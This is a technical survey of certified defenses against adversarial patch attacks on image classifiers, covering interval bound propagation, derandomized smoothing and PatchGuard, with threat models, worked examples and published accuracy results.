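# Certified defenses against adversarial patches: interval bound propagation and the methods that followed

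## Patch attacks and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "banana" or "stop sign". An adversarial patch is a small region of the picture that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make the classifier return a wrong label, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Researchers have proposed many defenses against patches and broken a good number of them, which led to interest in certified defenses. A certified defense supplies a mathematical proof, for a particular image, that no patch up to a given size can change the label. The first appeared in 2020 and uses interval bound propagation, a way of computing limits on how much an attacker can change the value of each unit in a network. Later methods classify many small pieces of the image and count votes, or cover parts of the image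 in turn and compare the results.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in its present form in *Adversarial Patch*. They made a sticker on an ordinary color printer and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a standard classifier, labeled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. They had trained the patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker could use it without knowing the scene, and anyone could print a copy. The sticker was easy to see, but they thought this mattered little because many systems run with nobody checking the inputs, and a person who notices the sticker may take it for art. Soon afterwards, *LaVAN* (2018) reported that visible noise on 2% of the pixels, none of it over the main object, fooled the Inception v3 classifier with very high success rates.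 More recently, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, used patches to make robot arms pick up a different object from the one the user had asked for.

### The threat model

A certificate has meaning only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Most work on patches uses the same one, which *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) sets out clearly. The attacker picks one square anywhere in the image, even on top of the object, and sets every pixel inside it to any value. The defender knows an upper limit on the square's size but nothing about its position. The attacker also has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights, and of the defense, an assumption known as "white-box".

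In symbols, let $x$ be the original image, $x''$ an arbitrary image of the same size, and $r$ a mask that equals 0 inside the square and 1 outside it. The set of images the attacker can produce is

$$A(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot x'' \;:\; r \in R \,\}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $R$ holds one mask for each position of the square. Outside the square the image is the original, and inside it is anything at all.

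This set is enormous, mainly because there are so many ways to fill the patch. A 5×5 square fits into a 32×32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, few enough for a computer to check one at a time. But each position holds 75 color values (25 pixels, three channels) with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{180}$ ways to fill it. A certified defense needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

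An attacker who may change every pixel in the square may also leave some unchanged, so $A(x)$ already includes any cross, diagonal line or irregular blob that fits inside the square. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, which introduced the first certified defense. A shape that doesn't fit inside the square is not covered, even if it has fewer pixels. For example, a certificate for a 5×5 square excludes a strip one pixel high and ten long, as well as two tiny stickers at opposite corners of the image. The certificate does cover accidental changes within the square. Huang, Ma and Li (2021) observe in *PatchCensor* that a blurred spot on the lens is another way of filling the region, since the threat model puts no limit on how much a pixel changes.

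Most earlier research on fooling classifiers used a different threat model, in which the attacker may alter every pixel by a tiny amount. This is easy to do to an image file, but in a physical scene the attacker would have to repaint everything in view, including the background. Huang and colleagues explain that printers reproduce faint differences badly, cameras may not register them, and changes in the surroundings obscure much of what remains. A sticker avoids most of these problems because it has strong colors and covers a small area. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), printed patches and posters are the most widely used way to attack systems that read traffic signs.

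Wang and colleagues also tried published attacks on four commercial car models whose networks they could not inspect, building the patches on publicly available substitutes. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute network and car, 28 had no effect, although the attacks worked every time against certain functions. The white-box assumption is therefore pessimistic for a closed commercial system. The case for keeping it is that a defender can seldom be sure what an attacker knows, and a proof that holds against a fully informed attacker also covers those who know less.

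The threat model is optimistic in assuming that the attacker can change only one small square of the image. This assumption fits an attacker with a sticker, but Hayes (2018) notes in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* that someone who uploads a picture to an online classification service controls the entire file. Such an attacker has no reason to stay inside a square.

Nearly all the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits, which Chiang and colleagues tested with 2×2 and 5×5 patches. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs, 32×32 pixels each, in ten classes such as "dog" and "truck"; the usual patches are 2×2 (0.4% of the pixels) and 5×5 (2.4%). ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers typically crop to 224×224 pixels and test with patches covering 1%, 2% or 3%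 of the area. A 2% patch on ImageNet is about 32×32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Two filters that failed

The obvious defense is to find the patch and remove it before classifying the picture. Two methods from 2018 did this, each relying on a trait common to patches at the time.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) introduces a filter that looks for sharp differences between neighboring pixels, because these tend to occur inside a patch. The filter measures the differences and divides the picture into overlapping 15×15-pixel blocks. In blocks where the average difference exceeds a threshold, it multiplies each pixel by $1 - \lambda g$, where $g$ is the size of the difference on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the paper's tests on ImageNet with Inception v3, a 42×42 patch, about 2% of the 299×299 input, cut accuracy from 75.6%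 to 11.0%. The filter restored it to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on pictures without a patch by about four and a half points.

Hayes's method, Digital Watermarking, treats the patch as a watermark to remove. It computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the classifier's output. These pixels are scattered in a normal photograph but clustered in a patched one, so the method blacks out dense clusters. With patches covering 2% of the image, it restored the correct label in 63% of cases where the attacker sought any wrong label. It also misclassified 12% of clean images.

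Both papers include tests against informed attackers. Naseer and colleagues ran an attack designed to get around filters, which succeeded 18% of the time against their defense and 88% of the time with no defense. Hayes found that the share of images his method rescued fell from 98.0% to 4.6% if the attacker could scatter the altered pixels over the whole image. When the altered pixels had to stay within 5% of the image, the share was still 91.2%, and he concluded that an attacker confined to a small region could not get past the defense.

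Chiang and colleagues then repeated the tests on the same networks. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which favors the defender. They could mostly reproduce the published results against an attack that ignored the filter. Next, they had the attack search for patches that defeated the filter and classifier together.

| Defense | Attack | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
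|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | ignores the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | takes the filter into account | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | ignores the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | takes the filter into account | 13% | 8% | 5% |

*Accuracy on ImageNet under attack, as measured by Chiang and colleagues.*

The 78% figure was correct for the attack tested, but both it and the earlier finding that an informed attack had mostly failed were very poor guides to what the next attack would do. When a search finds no harmful patch, either none exists or the search was not good enough. The failed search alone doesn't show which is true, which is why a proof is desirable.

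### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

The quantity everyone would like to know is the share of images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does. Chiang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \min_{p,\,l}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x,p,l)) = y\big]$$

Here $A(x,p,l)$ is the image $x$ with patch $p$ at location $l$, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the true label. The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the minimum is over the attacker's choices of patch and location, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images. In general, nobody can compute that minimum exactly for a real network, so papers report lower and upper bounds on it.

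*Clean accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with no attack. *Empirical accuracy under attack* is the share it still labels correctly when each image carries the strongest patch that one particular attack finds. *Certified accuracy* is the share it labels correctly and for which the defender has proved that no allowed patch changes the label.

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, a classifier labels 80 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. An attack program searches for a harmful patch for each of those 80 and finds one for 22, leaving an empirical accuracy of 58%. A separate verification program proves 45 images safe, so certified accuracy is 45%. True robustness is therefore between 45% and 58%. The gap consists of 13 images that the verifier could not prove safe but for which the attack found no harmful patch.

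Suppose that five of those 13 are safe, so the true figure is 50%. A stronger attack might break six of the others and lower the empirical figure to 52%. A sharper proof technique might certify three of the five and raise the certified figure to 48%. No improvement in attacks or proofs can move either figure past 50%. If an attack succeeded on a certified image, the proof or the code would have to contain an error.

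The 20 photographs that the classifier got wrong at the outset count as failures because the attacker can choose to leave the picture unchanged. Robustness therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy. When Chiang and colleagues tested Digital Watermarking on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, they measured 59.3% accuracy under an attack that ignored the defense's filter and only 45.3% on clean images. Accuracy was lower on clean images because the filter always blacks out something, which tends to be the patch when there is one and is part of the object otherwise. The 59.3% was not a valid estimate of robustness because it exceeded clean accuracy, and an attack that took the filter into account reduced accuracy to 15.6%.

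A low certified accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be fragile or the proof technique may be too crude to show that it is robust.

The proof also normally starts from a clean image and its true label. In deployment, an image from a camera at a junction may already contain a patch, and no one has labeled it. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images "in the wild". Their certified accuracy is a guarantee about the test images, but only an estimate for new ones, and its reliability depends on how closely the new images resemble the test set. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, try to solve part of this problem with certificates for incoming images that may already contain a patch.

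### Recovery and detection

The guarantee described so far, that the defended classifier returns $y$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$, is called *certified recovery*. *Certified detection* is a weaker guarantee for a system with a classifier $f$ and an alarm. It ensures that the alarm goes off whenever a patched image $x'$ in $A(x)$ makes $f(x')$ differ from $y$. The classifier may therefore give a wrong label as long as the alarm goes off, and the alarm may also go off when a patch leaves the label correct.

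An early example, *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), shows why detection is easier than recovery. To protect MNIST digits from a 5×5 patch, it slides a 7×7 blank square over the image and classifies the result at each position. Wherever the patch is, nine positions of the square cover it completely, so the attacker cannot influence those nine answers. If they disagree with the rest, the image may have been attacked. Recovery is harder because the defender must also work out which answer is correct.

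Whether an alarm is good enough depends on what can be done after it goes off. Huang and colleagues favor detection where there is a fallback, such as a driver who can take the wheel. They add that recovery is sometimes impossible because the patch covers the part of the image that identifies the object. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can trigger the alarm continually, and a driverless car has nobody to hand over to. Both points seem right, but for different systems. Alarms are much easier to handle at a checkpoint with a guard on duty than in a driverless car at speed.

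Even within detection, definitions vary. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, distinguish methods that guarantee detection of every harmful patched image from methods that guarantee detection of every label change. These guarantees differ when the classifier mislabels the original image. Suppose it misreads a cliff warning sign as a sign lifting the speed limit, but the image happens to trigger the alarm. An attacker then adds a patch that silences the alarm and keeps the wrong label. The second guarantee still holds because the label has not changed, but the car continues without a warning.

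A detector that raised an alarm on every image would fully satisfy either definition but be useless, so a certified detection rate should be reported with the false alarm rate on clean images. It also should not be ranked against certified recovery rates, because 60% certified detection lets an attacker stop the system from answering on every one of those images, which 60% certified recovery rules out.

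## Chiang et al.: certifying patches with interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues' defense offers certified recovery. Its main tool is interval bound propagation (IBP), which research groups led by Sven Gowal and Matthew Mirman developed in 2018 against attacks that change every pixel slightly. For each unit in the network, IBP calculates a range containing every value the unit could take, whatever the attacker puts in the patch. If the output ranges guarantee that the true class scores highest, no patch can change the label.

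### Passing ranges through a network

Most layers of an image classifier take weighted sums of their inputs and pass each sum through a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that the inputs to a layer lie between lower limits $\underline{z}$ and upper limits $\overline{z}$. Let $c = (\overline{z} + \underline{z})/2$ be the midpoints of these ranges and $r = (\overline{z} - \underline{z})/2$ their half-widths. With weights $W$ and constants $b$, the weighted sums lie between

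$$Wc - |W|\,r + b \quad \text{and} \quad Wc + |W|\,r + b$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the top of its range, and a negative weight when its input is at the bottom. The absolute values take care of both cases. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two limits gives the new limits.

The last layer produces a score for each class. Write $m_y$ for the margin, the score of the true class minus the score of class $y$, and $\underline{m}_y$ for its lower limit. The image earns a certificate if

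$$\underline{m}_y \ge 0 \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

The simplest way to get $\underline{m}_y$ is to subtract the highest possible score of class $y$ from the lowest possible score of the true class. This loses information, because the same hidden unit often raises both scores. Chiang et al. therefore follow Gowal et al. and build the subtraction into the last layer's weights, so that the rule above bounds the difference directly.

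### One pass for each location

For a patch at a known location, the starting ranges are easy to write down. Each pixel inside the patch ranges over [0, 1], from black to full brightness, and each pixel outside has its original value as both limits. One pass through the network then covers every possible filling of the patch. The attacker also chooses the location, so the method makes a separate pass for each location $l$ in the set $\mathbb{L}$ of possible ones and keeps the worst margin for each class:

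$$\underline{m}_y(\mathbb{L}) = \min_{l \in \mathbb{L}} \underline{m}_y(l)$$

In a small example, an image has three pixels with values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the patch is one pixel wide. The network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3)$. The true class has score $3h_1$ and the only other class has score $h_1 + h_2$, so the margin is $2h_1 - h_2$. On the clean image, the margin is 2 × 1.4 − 1.0 = 1.8.

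If the patch covers the first pixel, $h_1$ can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 and $h_2$ stays at 1.0. The margin is therefore at least 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If we had bounded the two scores separately and then subtracted, we would have got 1.8 − 2.6 = −0.8, which gives no certificate. The same calculation applies to the other patch locations.

| Pixels the attacker controls | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Lower bound on margin | True minimum |
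|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 to 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Last | 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All three at once | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −2 | −1 |

The bounds for the three single-pixel patches are all positive, so the image is certified. The bound for the middle pixel, however, is far too pessimistic. It combines the lowest value of $h_1$, which requires $x_2 = 0$, with the highest value of $h_2$, which requires $x_2 = 1$, but $x_2$ cannot take both values at once. The true margin is $1.2 + x_2$, which cannot fall below 1.2. The bound is loose because IBP stores a separate range for each unit and does not track that the units depend on the same pixel. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

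The bottom row shows why a single pass with every pixel free can't replace separate passes. Its bound of −2 certifies nothing, partly because the bound is again loose and partly because the pass includes images that a one-pixel patch can't produce, such as (0, 0, 1), which has a margin of −1.

An $n \times n$ patch has $(m - n + 1)^2$ possible locations in an $m \times m$ image, and each location needs its own pass. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image therefore needs 784 passes, and a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 ImageNet image needs 37,249. Chiang and colleagues found this amount of computation tolerable for certifying CIFAR-10 images, since each test image needs it only once. Training takes much more because it goes through the whole training set up to 200 times.

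### Training on the worst margins

IBP is generally too loose to certify much on an ordinary network. The remedy is to train the network so that its bounds come out well. The interval rules are simple enough for the usual training algorithm to work through them, so Chiang and colleagues put the worst-case margins into the standard classification loss in place of the ordinary ones. For true class $t$ the loss is

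$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{y \neq t} e^{-\underline{m}_y(\mathbb{L})}\Big)$$

which is small only if every worst-case margin is well above zero.

Training is unstable if it starts with the full range of pixel values. The ranges inside the patch therefore start at zero width, which amounts to ordinary training, and grow to full width over the first 61 of 100 rounds on MNIST or 121 of 200 on CIFAR-10. Chiang and colleagues left out the ordinary loss on clean images, which Gowal's group had included in the objective, because it did not improve their certified results.

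Chiang et al. compared three ways of choosing patch locations during training. *All-patch* training makes a pass for every location. *Random-patch* training picks a few locations at random for each image. *Guided-patch* training is meant to pick the most harmful locations, those with the worst margins. There are at most as many of these as there are classes. A second network, a U-net (a design from medical imaging that returns a value for each position in a picture), predicts the margin for every location and class. The method draws one location per class, favoring those with low predicted margins, and computes the true bounds there. It then corrects the U-net at those locations.

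| Locations used in training | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 961 | 39.9% | 50.9% | 56.4 |
| 10 guided | 36.0% | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| 10 random | 35.6% | 51.9% | 0.8 |

*CIFAR-10 with 2×2 patches, averaged over three small networks, from Chiang and colleagues.*

The final certification checks every location under all three training strategies, so training on fewer locations can lower certified accuracy but never makes a certificate invalid. Training on ten random locations came within about four points of all-patch training with a seventieth of the computation. Sampling works less well for larger patches: on MNIST with 5×5 patches, all-patch training certified 60.4% of images, ten guided locations 53.1% and ten random ones 49.6%.

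The paper also tests a shortcut called bound pooling, which merges the ranges for neighboring locations after an early layer and continues with the merged ranges. In the three-pixel example, merging all three locations gives 0.6 to 1.8 for $h_1$ and 0.4 to 1.6 for $h_2$. The bound on the margin falls to −0.4, so the certificate is lost. On CIFAR-10 with 2×2 patches, pooling 16 neighboring locations cut the training time of one small network from 22.5 to 16.3 hours but lowered its certified accuracy from 41.6% to 37.1%. Guided training reached 39.8% on that network and took far less time.

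Sampling mainly helped by making it practical to train a larger network. Chiang and colleagues estimated that all-patch training of a wide network with five convolutional layers and 17 million weights would take about 360 hours, which seems to be elapsed time on four GPUs, or some 1,440 GPU-hours. With 20 sampled locations per image, training took 15 to 24 hours. The U-net used in guided training helped little at this size. For 2×2 patches, guided training certified 51.9% of images, against 50.8% for random training. For 5×5 patches, random training was slightly ahead, with 30.3% against 29.6%, and took about two-thirds of the time.

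### How much it certified

| Dataset and patch | Network | Certified accuracy (clean accuracy) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | small | 91.6% (98.5%) | 93.9% |
| MNIST, 5×5 | small | 62.0% (92.9%) | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | small | 41.6% (48.6%) | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | small | 24.9% (33.9%) | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | large | 51.9% (65.8%) | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | large | 30.3% (47.8%) | not reported |

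*Main results of Chiang and colleagues. The attack figures come from 400 images.*

For the small networks, certified accuracy is two to four points below accuracy under attack. Loose intervals therefore lowered certified accuracy by at most a few points, allowing for sampling error in the attack results. The intervals were loose in the three-pixel example, but training favors networks for which interval bounds are nearly exact.

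The main drawback is lower clean accuracy. Small CIFAR-10 networks without a defense label 66.5% of clean images correctly, but only 0.4% under a 5×5 patch attack. The certified version resists the attack far better but labels only 33.9% of clean images correctly. Chiang and colleagues report about 89% clean accuracy for the large architecture, presumably with ordinary training. The version that certifies against 5×5 patches reaches 47.8%, so it mislabels more than half of clean images in a ten-class task. Few people would deploy such a classifier, but its 30.3% certified accuracy was a guarantee, at a time when the published filters had failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

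Chiang et al. thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet in its existing form. One reason is the number of possible patch locations, 37,249, and another is the loss of clean accuracy on a much easier dataset.

#### Other shapes and scattered pixels

A network trained on square patches may also be certified against another shape, such as a long strip, if the verifier is rerun with the strip's pixels free to vary. Chiang and colleagues tested several shapes on networks trained only on squares. On CIFAR-10, with patches of 25 pixels or slightly more for some shapes, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 30.1% for diamonds, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangle. The drop was larger on MNIST, from 59.7% for 25-pixel squares to 32.4% for lines, perhaps because a line can cut across a whole digit.

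They also adapted IBP to an attacker who can change any $k$ pixels anywhere in the image. There are more than $10^{22}$ ways to choose ten pixels from an MNIST image, so running a pass for each choice is infeasible. But a pixel's value can change by at most 1, so $k$ pixels can move a first-layer unit by no more than the sum of its $k$ largest absolute weights. Using that sum as the half-width of the unit's range covers all choices in one pass. With $k = 10$, a fully connected network reached a certified accuracy of 86.8% on MNIST (95.2% clean) and 25.6% on CIFAR-10 (37.0% clean).

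Convolutional networks did worse, with 75.9% against 90.8% on MNIST at $k = 4$. Each of their first-layer units takes input from a small window, and the rule in effect lets the attacker put all $k$ pixels in every window at once. Chiang and colleagues compared their results with Random Ablation, a 2019 method by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi that classifies images with most of the pixels hidden. At $k = 10$, Random Ablation certified only 29.2% on MNIST, but it outperformed their method on the photographs of CIFAR-10, certifying 45.0% with a clean accuracy of 78.3%.

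### Interval bounds since 2020

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, used Chiang's interval training for patches on fully connected networks, but verified the networks with zonotopes, which are shapes that record how units vary together. In the three-pixel example, a zonotope would account for $h_1$ and $h_2$ both rising with $x_2$ and give the exact minimum of 1.2.

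Zonotopes take longer to compute, so Fischer and colleagues looked for ways to reuse work between locations. They first prove that a box of values at an intermediate layer is safe. If the values that a patch can produce at that layer fit inside the box, the proof for that location can stop there. On one MNIST network, the values fit for 94.1% of the locations of a 2×2 patch, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Across their networks, verification was 1.2 to 2 times faster, but the number of locations to check stayed the same. On the same MNIST network, the verifier succeeded at 97.0% of individual locations but certified only 81% of the 100 test images, because an image is certified only if all 729 locations succeed.

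Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, treat the patch's position as an unknown in an optimization problem instead of checking each location separately. They then replace that problem with an easier one whose solution is still a valid bound. On a small MNIST network, the method verified 91% of 100 images, while earlier verifiers reached at most 70%. The comparison favors the new method because the earlier verifiers had to allow for changes across the whole image. Its threat model is also much weaker than Chiang's. The attacker can alter only one block of four pixels from a fixed grid, by a limited amount, so the guarantee doesn't cover a 2×2 patch that straddles two blocks. Each proof also rules out only one chosen wrong label. Nakagawa and colleagues have not yet tried convolutional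 networks or larger images.

IBP has remained much more important for its original problem, small changes to the whole image, than for patches. The best certified training methods in 2026 still build on it, even though tighter bounds exist. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to interval bounds being relatively smooth and continuous. Tighter bounds can jump as the weights change, which makes them harder to optimize. Researchers therefore usually train with loose bounds and verify the finished network with a more exact method.

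The newer training methods also soften the interval loss. SABR searches for a harmful change to the image and passes only a small box around it through the network, rather than the full set of allowed changes. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss under an actual attack. De Palma adds a "teacher", a network trained against attacks but without proofs, and has the certified network imitate its internal features. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, have it imitate the teacher's output scores instead, and report that this gives up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than imitating features does. However, De Palma describes the clean accuracy of the leading certified networks as "still far from ideal", a problem that Chiang's networks also had.

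It is unclear how much of this is real progress. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods with the same automatic procedure and compared the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For very small changes, up to 2/255 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10, SABR and MTL-IBP performed best. At 8/255, plain IBP was competitive, and the gains since its introduction were marginal. Kaulen and colleagues also found that a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the interval loss was crucial for the best trade-offs with plain IBP. Chiang and colleagues had dropped the ordinary loss after looking at certified accuracy alone, so their networks might have reached better clean accuracy with it, though nobody seems to have checked.

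*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) comes closest to testing the newer methods on patches. Jiang and colleagues trained networks against several kinds of small whole-image change, then applied Chiang's certification for 2×2 patches, which were not used in training. With a SABR network, they certified 68.9% of images on MNIST and 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The best of their proposed variants reached 77.4% and 16.0%, well short of the 91.6% and 51.9% that Chiang and colleagues had obtained by training on patches directly. Robustness to small changes across the whole image evidently carries over poorly to patches, where the changes are unlimited in size but confined to one area.

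No published work appears to train patch defenses with SABR, MTL-IBP or a teacher network. This looks feasible, since an attack could search for the worst patch at a location and IBP could then bound a small box around it. But the verifier would still need a pass for every location, and by the time these methods appeared, other defenses were certifying more images while losing much less clean accuracy.

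## Derandomized smoothing, PatchGuard and BagCert: counting local votes

The defenses that overtook interval bounds classify many small regions of the image separately and combine the answers, usually by counting votes, instead of calculating what a patch does inside the network. A patch can change only the votes of regions it overlaps. If it overlaps at most 8 of 32 regions, at least 24 votes stay the same whatever the attacker paints, so the proof is simple arithmetic. It holds for any network because it assumes that the attacker can set every vote from an overlapped region. However, a small region often shows too little of the object to identify it.

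### Derandomized smoothing

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, started from their earlier Random Ablation, which classifies an image from a few randomly chosen pixels. That method allows for altered pixels anywhere, so it does poorly against patches, whose pixels are adjacent. Classifying from a block of adjacent pixels works better. On an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block overlaps it in 25% of positions.

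Their most successful version keeps one vertical band of the image and replaces everything else with a special "no data" value. A network trained on such images classifies the band, and the method repeats this for every position. Bands wrap around the edge, so a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels wide, has 32 of them. An $m \times m$ patch overlaps at most $m + b - 1$ bands of width $b$. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the image earns a certificate when

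$$n_c > n_{c'} + 2(m + b - 1) \quad \text{for every other class } c'.$$

The factor of 2 is there because each exposed vote can leave the winner and go to the rival.

With bands four pixels wide and a 5×5 patch, 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 votes are exposed, so a lead above 16 is safe. Suppose "dog" beats "cat" by 24 votes to 7. The worst attack takes eight votes from "dog" and gives them to "cat", and "dog" still wins by 16 to 15. With 22 votes to 8, the same attack could make it 14 to 16, so there is no certificate. (Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so a lead of exactly 16 is sometimes enough.)

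The rule doesn't require the true label, so it works on an incoming image that may already contain a patch. If that image has a lead of 17, the clean original would have received the same label, since the two differ by only one patch, though that label may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues note in *MRCert* that voting methods can issue such certificates, but with lower clean accuracy.

"Derandomized" means that the method tries every band instead of drawing a sample. Random Ablation could not try every choice of pixels, because one version kept 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose them. A sample only estimates the vote shares, so the defender must allow for sampling error, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Trying all 32 bands gives the exact count and takes 32 passes through the network instead of 10,000 or more. In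 Levine and Feizi's comparison on CIFAR-10, a randomized version of band voting certified 50.4% of images, and counting every band raised this to 57.4%.

Derandomized smoothing also lets the network abstain when no class scores above a threshold, or vote for several classes. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 but raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%, because many bands of a handwritten digit image are black and would otherwise produce arbitrary votes.

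| Dataset and patch | Interval bounds | Derandomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | not feasible | 13.9% (44.6%) |

*Certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, as reported by Levine and Feizi. ImageNet images were 299×299 pixels.*

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy nearly doubled and clean accuracy rose by 36 points. Training took 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 15.4 for Chiang's best network. Interval bounds still did better on MNIST, probably because a thin slice of a digit carries so little information. The ImageNet result was the first certificate for patches on that dataset, though it looks poor. Its guaranteed accuracy roughly matched the accuracy that Local Gradients Smoothing had kept under Chiang's attack.

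### PatchGuard

Classifying every band separately is slow on large images. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it took 388 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 for an ordinary ResNet-50 network. A faster way to get local votes is to build a network with small receptive fields. BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge designed in 2019 to make classifications easier to interpret, resembles ResNet-50 but replaces many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. In one version, each final local output depends on a 17×17-pixel area of the image. ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 pixels across, larger than the image, so a patch anywhere can influence most of the outputs.

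A single pass through BagNet gives a score for every class at every location. BagNet averages these scores, so a patch can change the prediction by producing a few very large scores that outweigh all the others. Clipped BagNet, a 2020 defense by Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues, maps each score $u$ into the range −1 to 1 with the function $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$. If a patch can reach $k$ locations, those locations can contribute at most $2k$ to the difference between two classes' total scores, so the image is safe when the true class leads by more than $2k$ at the remaining locations. However, the corrupted scores still count toward the total.

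Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *PatchGuard*, remove suspicious scores instead. They first work out how many neighboring outputs a patch can reach in each direction:

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{m + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

Here $m$ is the width of the patch, $r$ is the width of the receptive field, $s$ is the spacing in pixels between neighboring receptive fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch and BagNet with $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, the window is six outputs wide, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of the 676 local outputs for an ImageNet image. Band voting is the case $r = 4$, $s = 1$, which gives the eight exposed votes found above.

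PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero and treats the rest as evidence for each class. For each class, it masks the window with the most evidence for that class and adds up what is left. It then predicts the class with the highest total.

If the attacker plants enough evidence for a wrong class to make the corrupted window the strongest one, the defense masks that window. If the attacker plants less, the corrupted window may stay unmasked, but the defense then removes at least as much evidence for that class elsewhere. Let $u$ be the wrong class's evidence outside the corrupted window, $a$ the evidence the attacker plants inside it, and $d$ the evidence for that class in the masked window. The final total is $u + a - d$. Since the corrupted window was itself a candidate for masking, $d \ge a$, so the total cannot exceed $u$.

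In a small example, six locations form a row and the window is one location wide. The evidence for the true class is 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and for a wrong class 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2. An attacker who controls the first location can raise the wrong class's evidence there to 100, but the mask removes it and leaves the wrong class with a total of 5. Raising it to 2 also leaves 5, because the mask removes one of the two 2s. The attacker can also erase the true class's 3 at the first location, and the mask then removes the other 3, so the true class wins by 6 to 5. The verifier repeats this calculation for every position of the window and certifies the image if the true class wins each time, as it does here.

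| Defense | Source of local votes | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 7.1% (49.5%) | 9.3% (84.2%) |
| PatchGuard | BagNet | 26.0% (54.6%) | 47.3% (83.9%) |
| Derandomized smoothing | bands | 14.0% (44.4%) | 56.2% (83.9%) |
| PatchGuard | bands | 15.7% (43.6%) | 57.7% (84.6%) |

*Certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, from Xiang and colleagues.*

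Masking helped BagNet a great deal but bands only slightly. However, much of the advantage over Clipped BagNet came from training. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet with the strongest evidence for the true class masked, to imitate certification. Without this step, PatchGuard certified 13.3% on ImageNet instead of 26.0%. Bands did better on CIFAR-10, where a small square of a tiny image shows very little.

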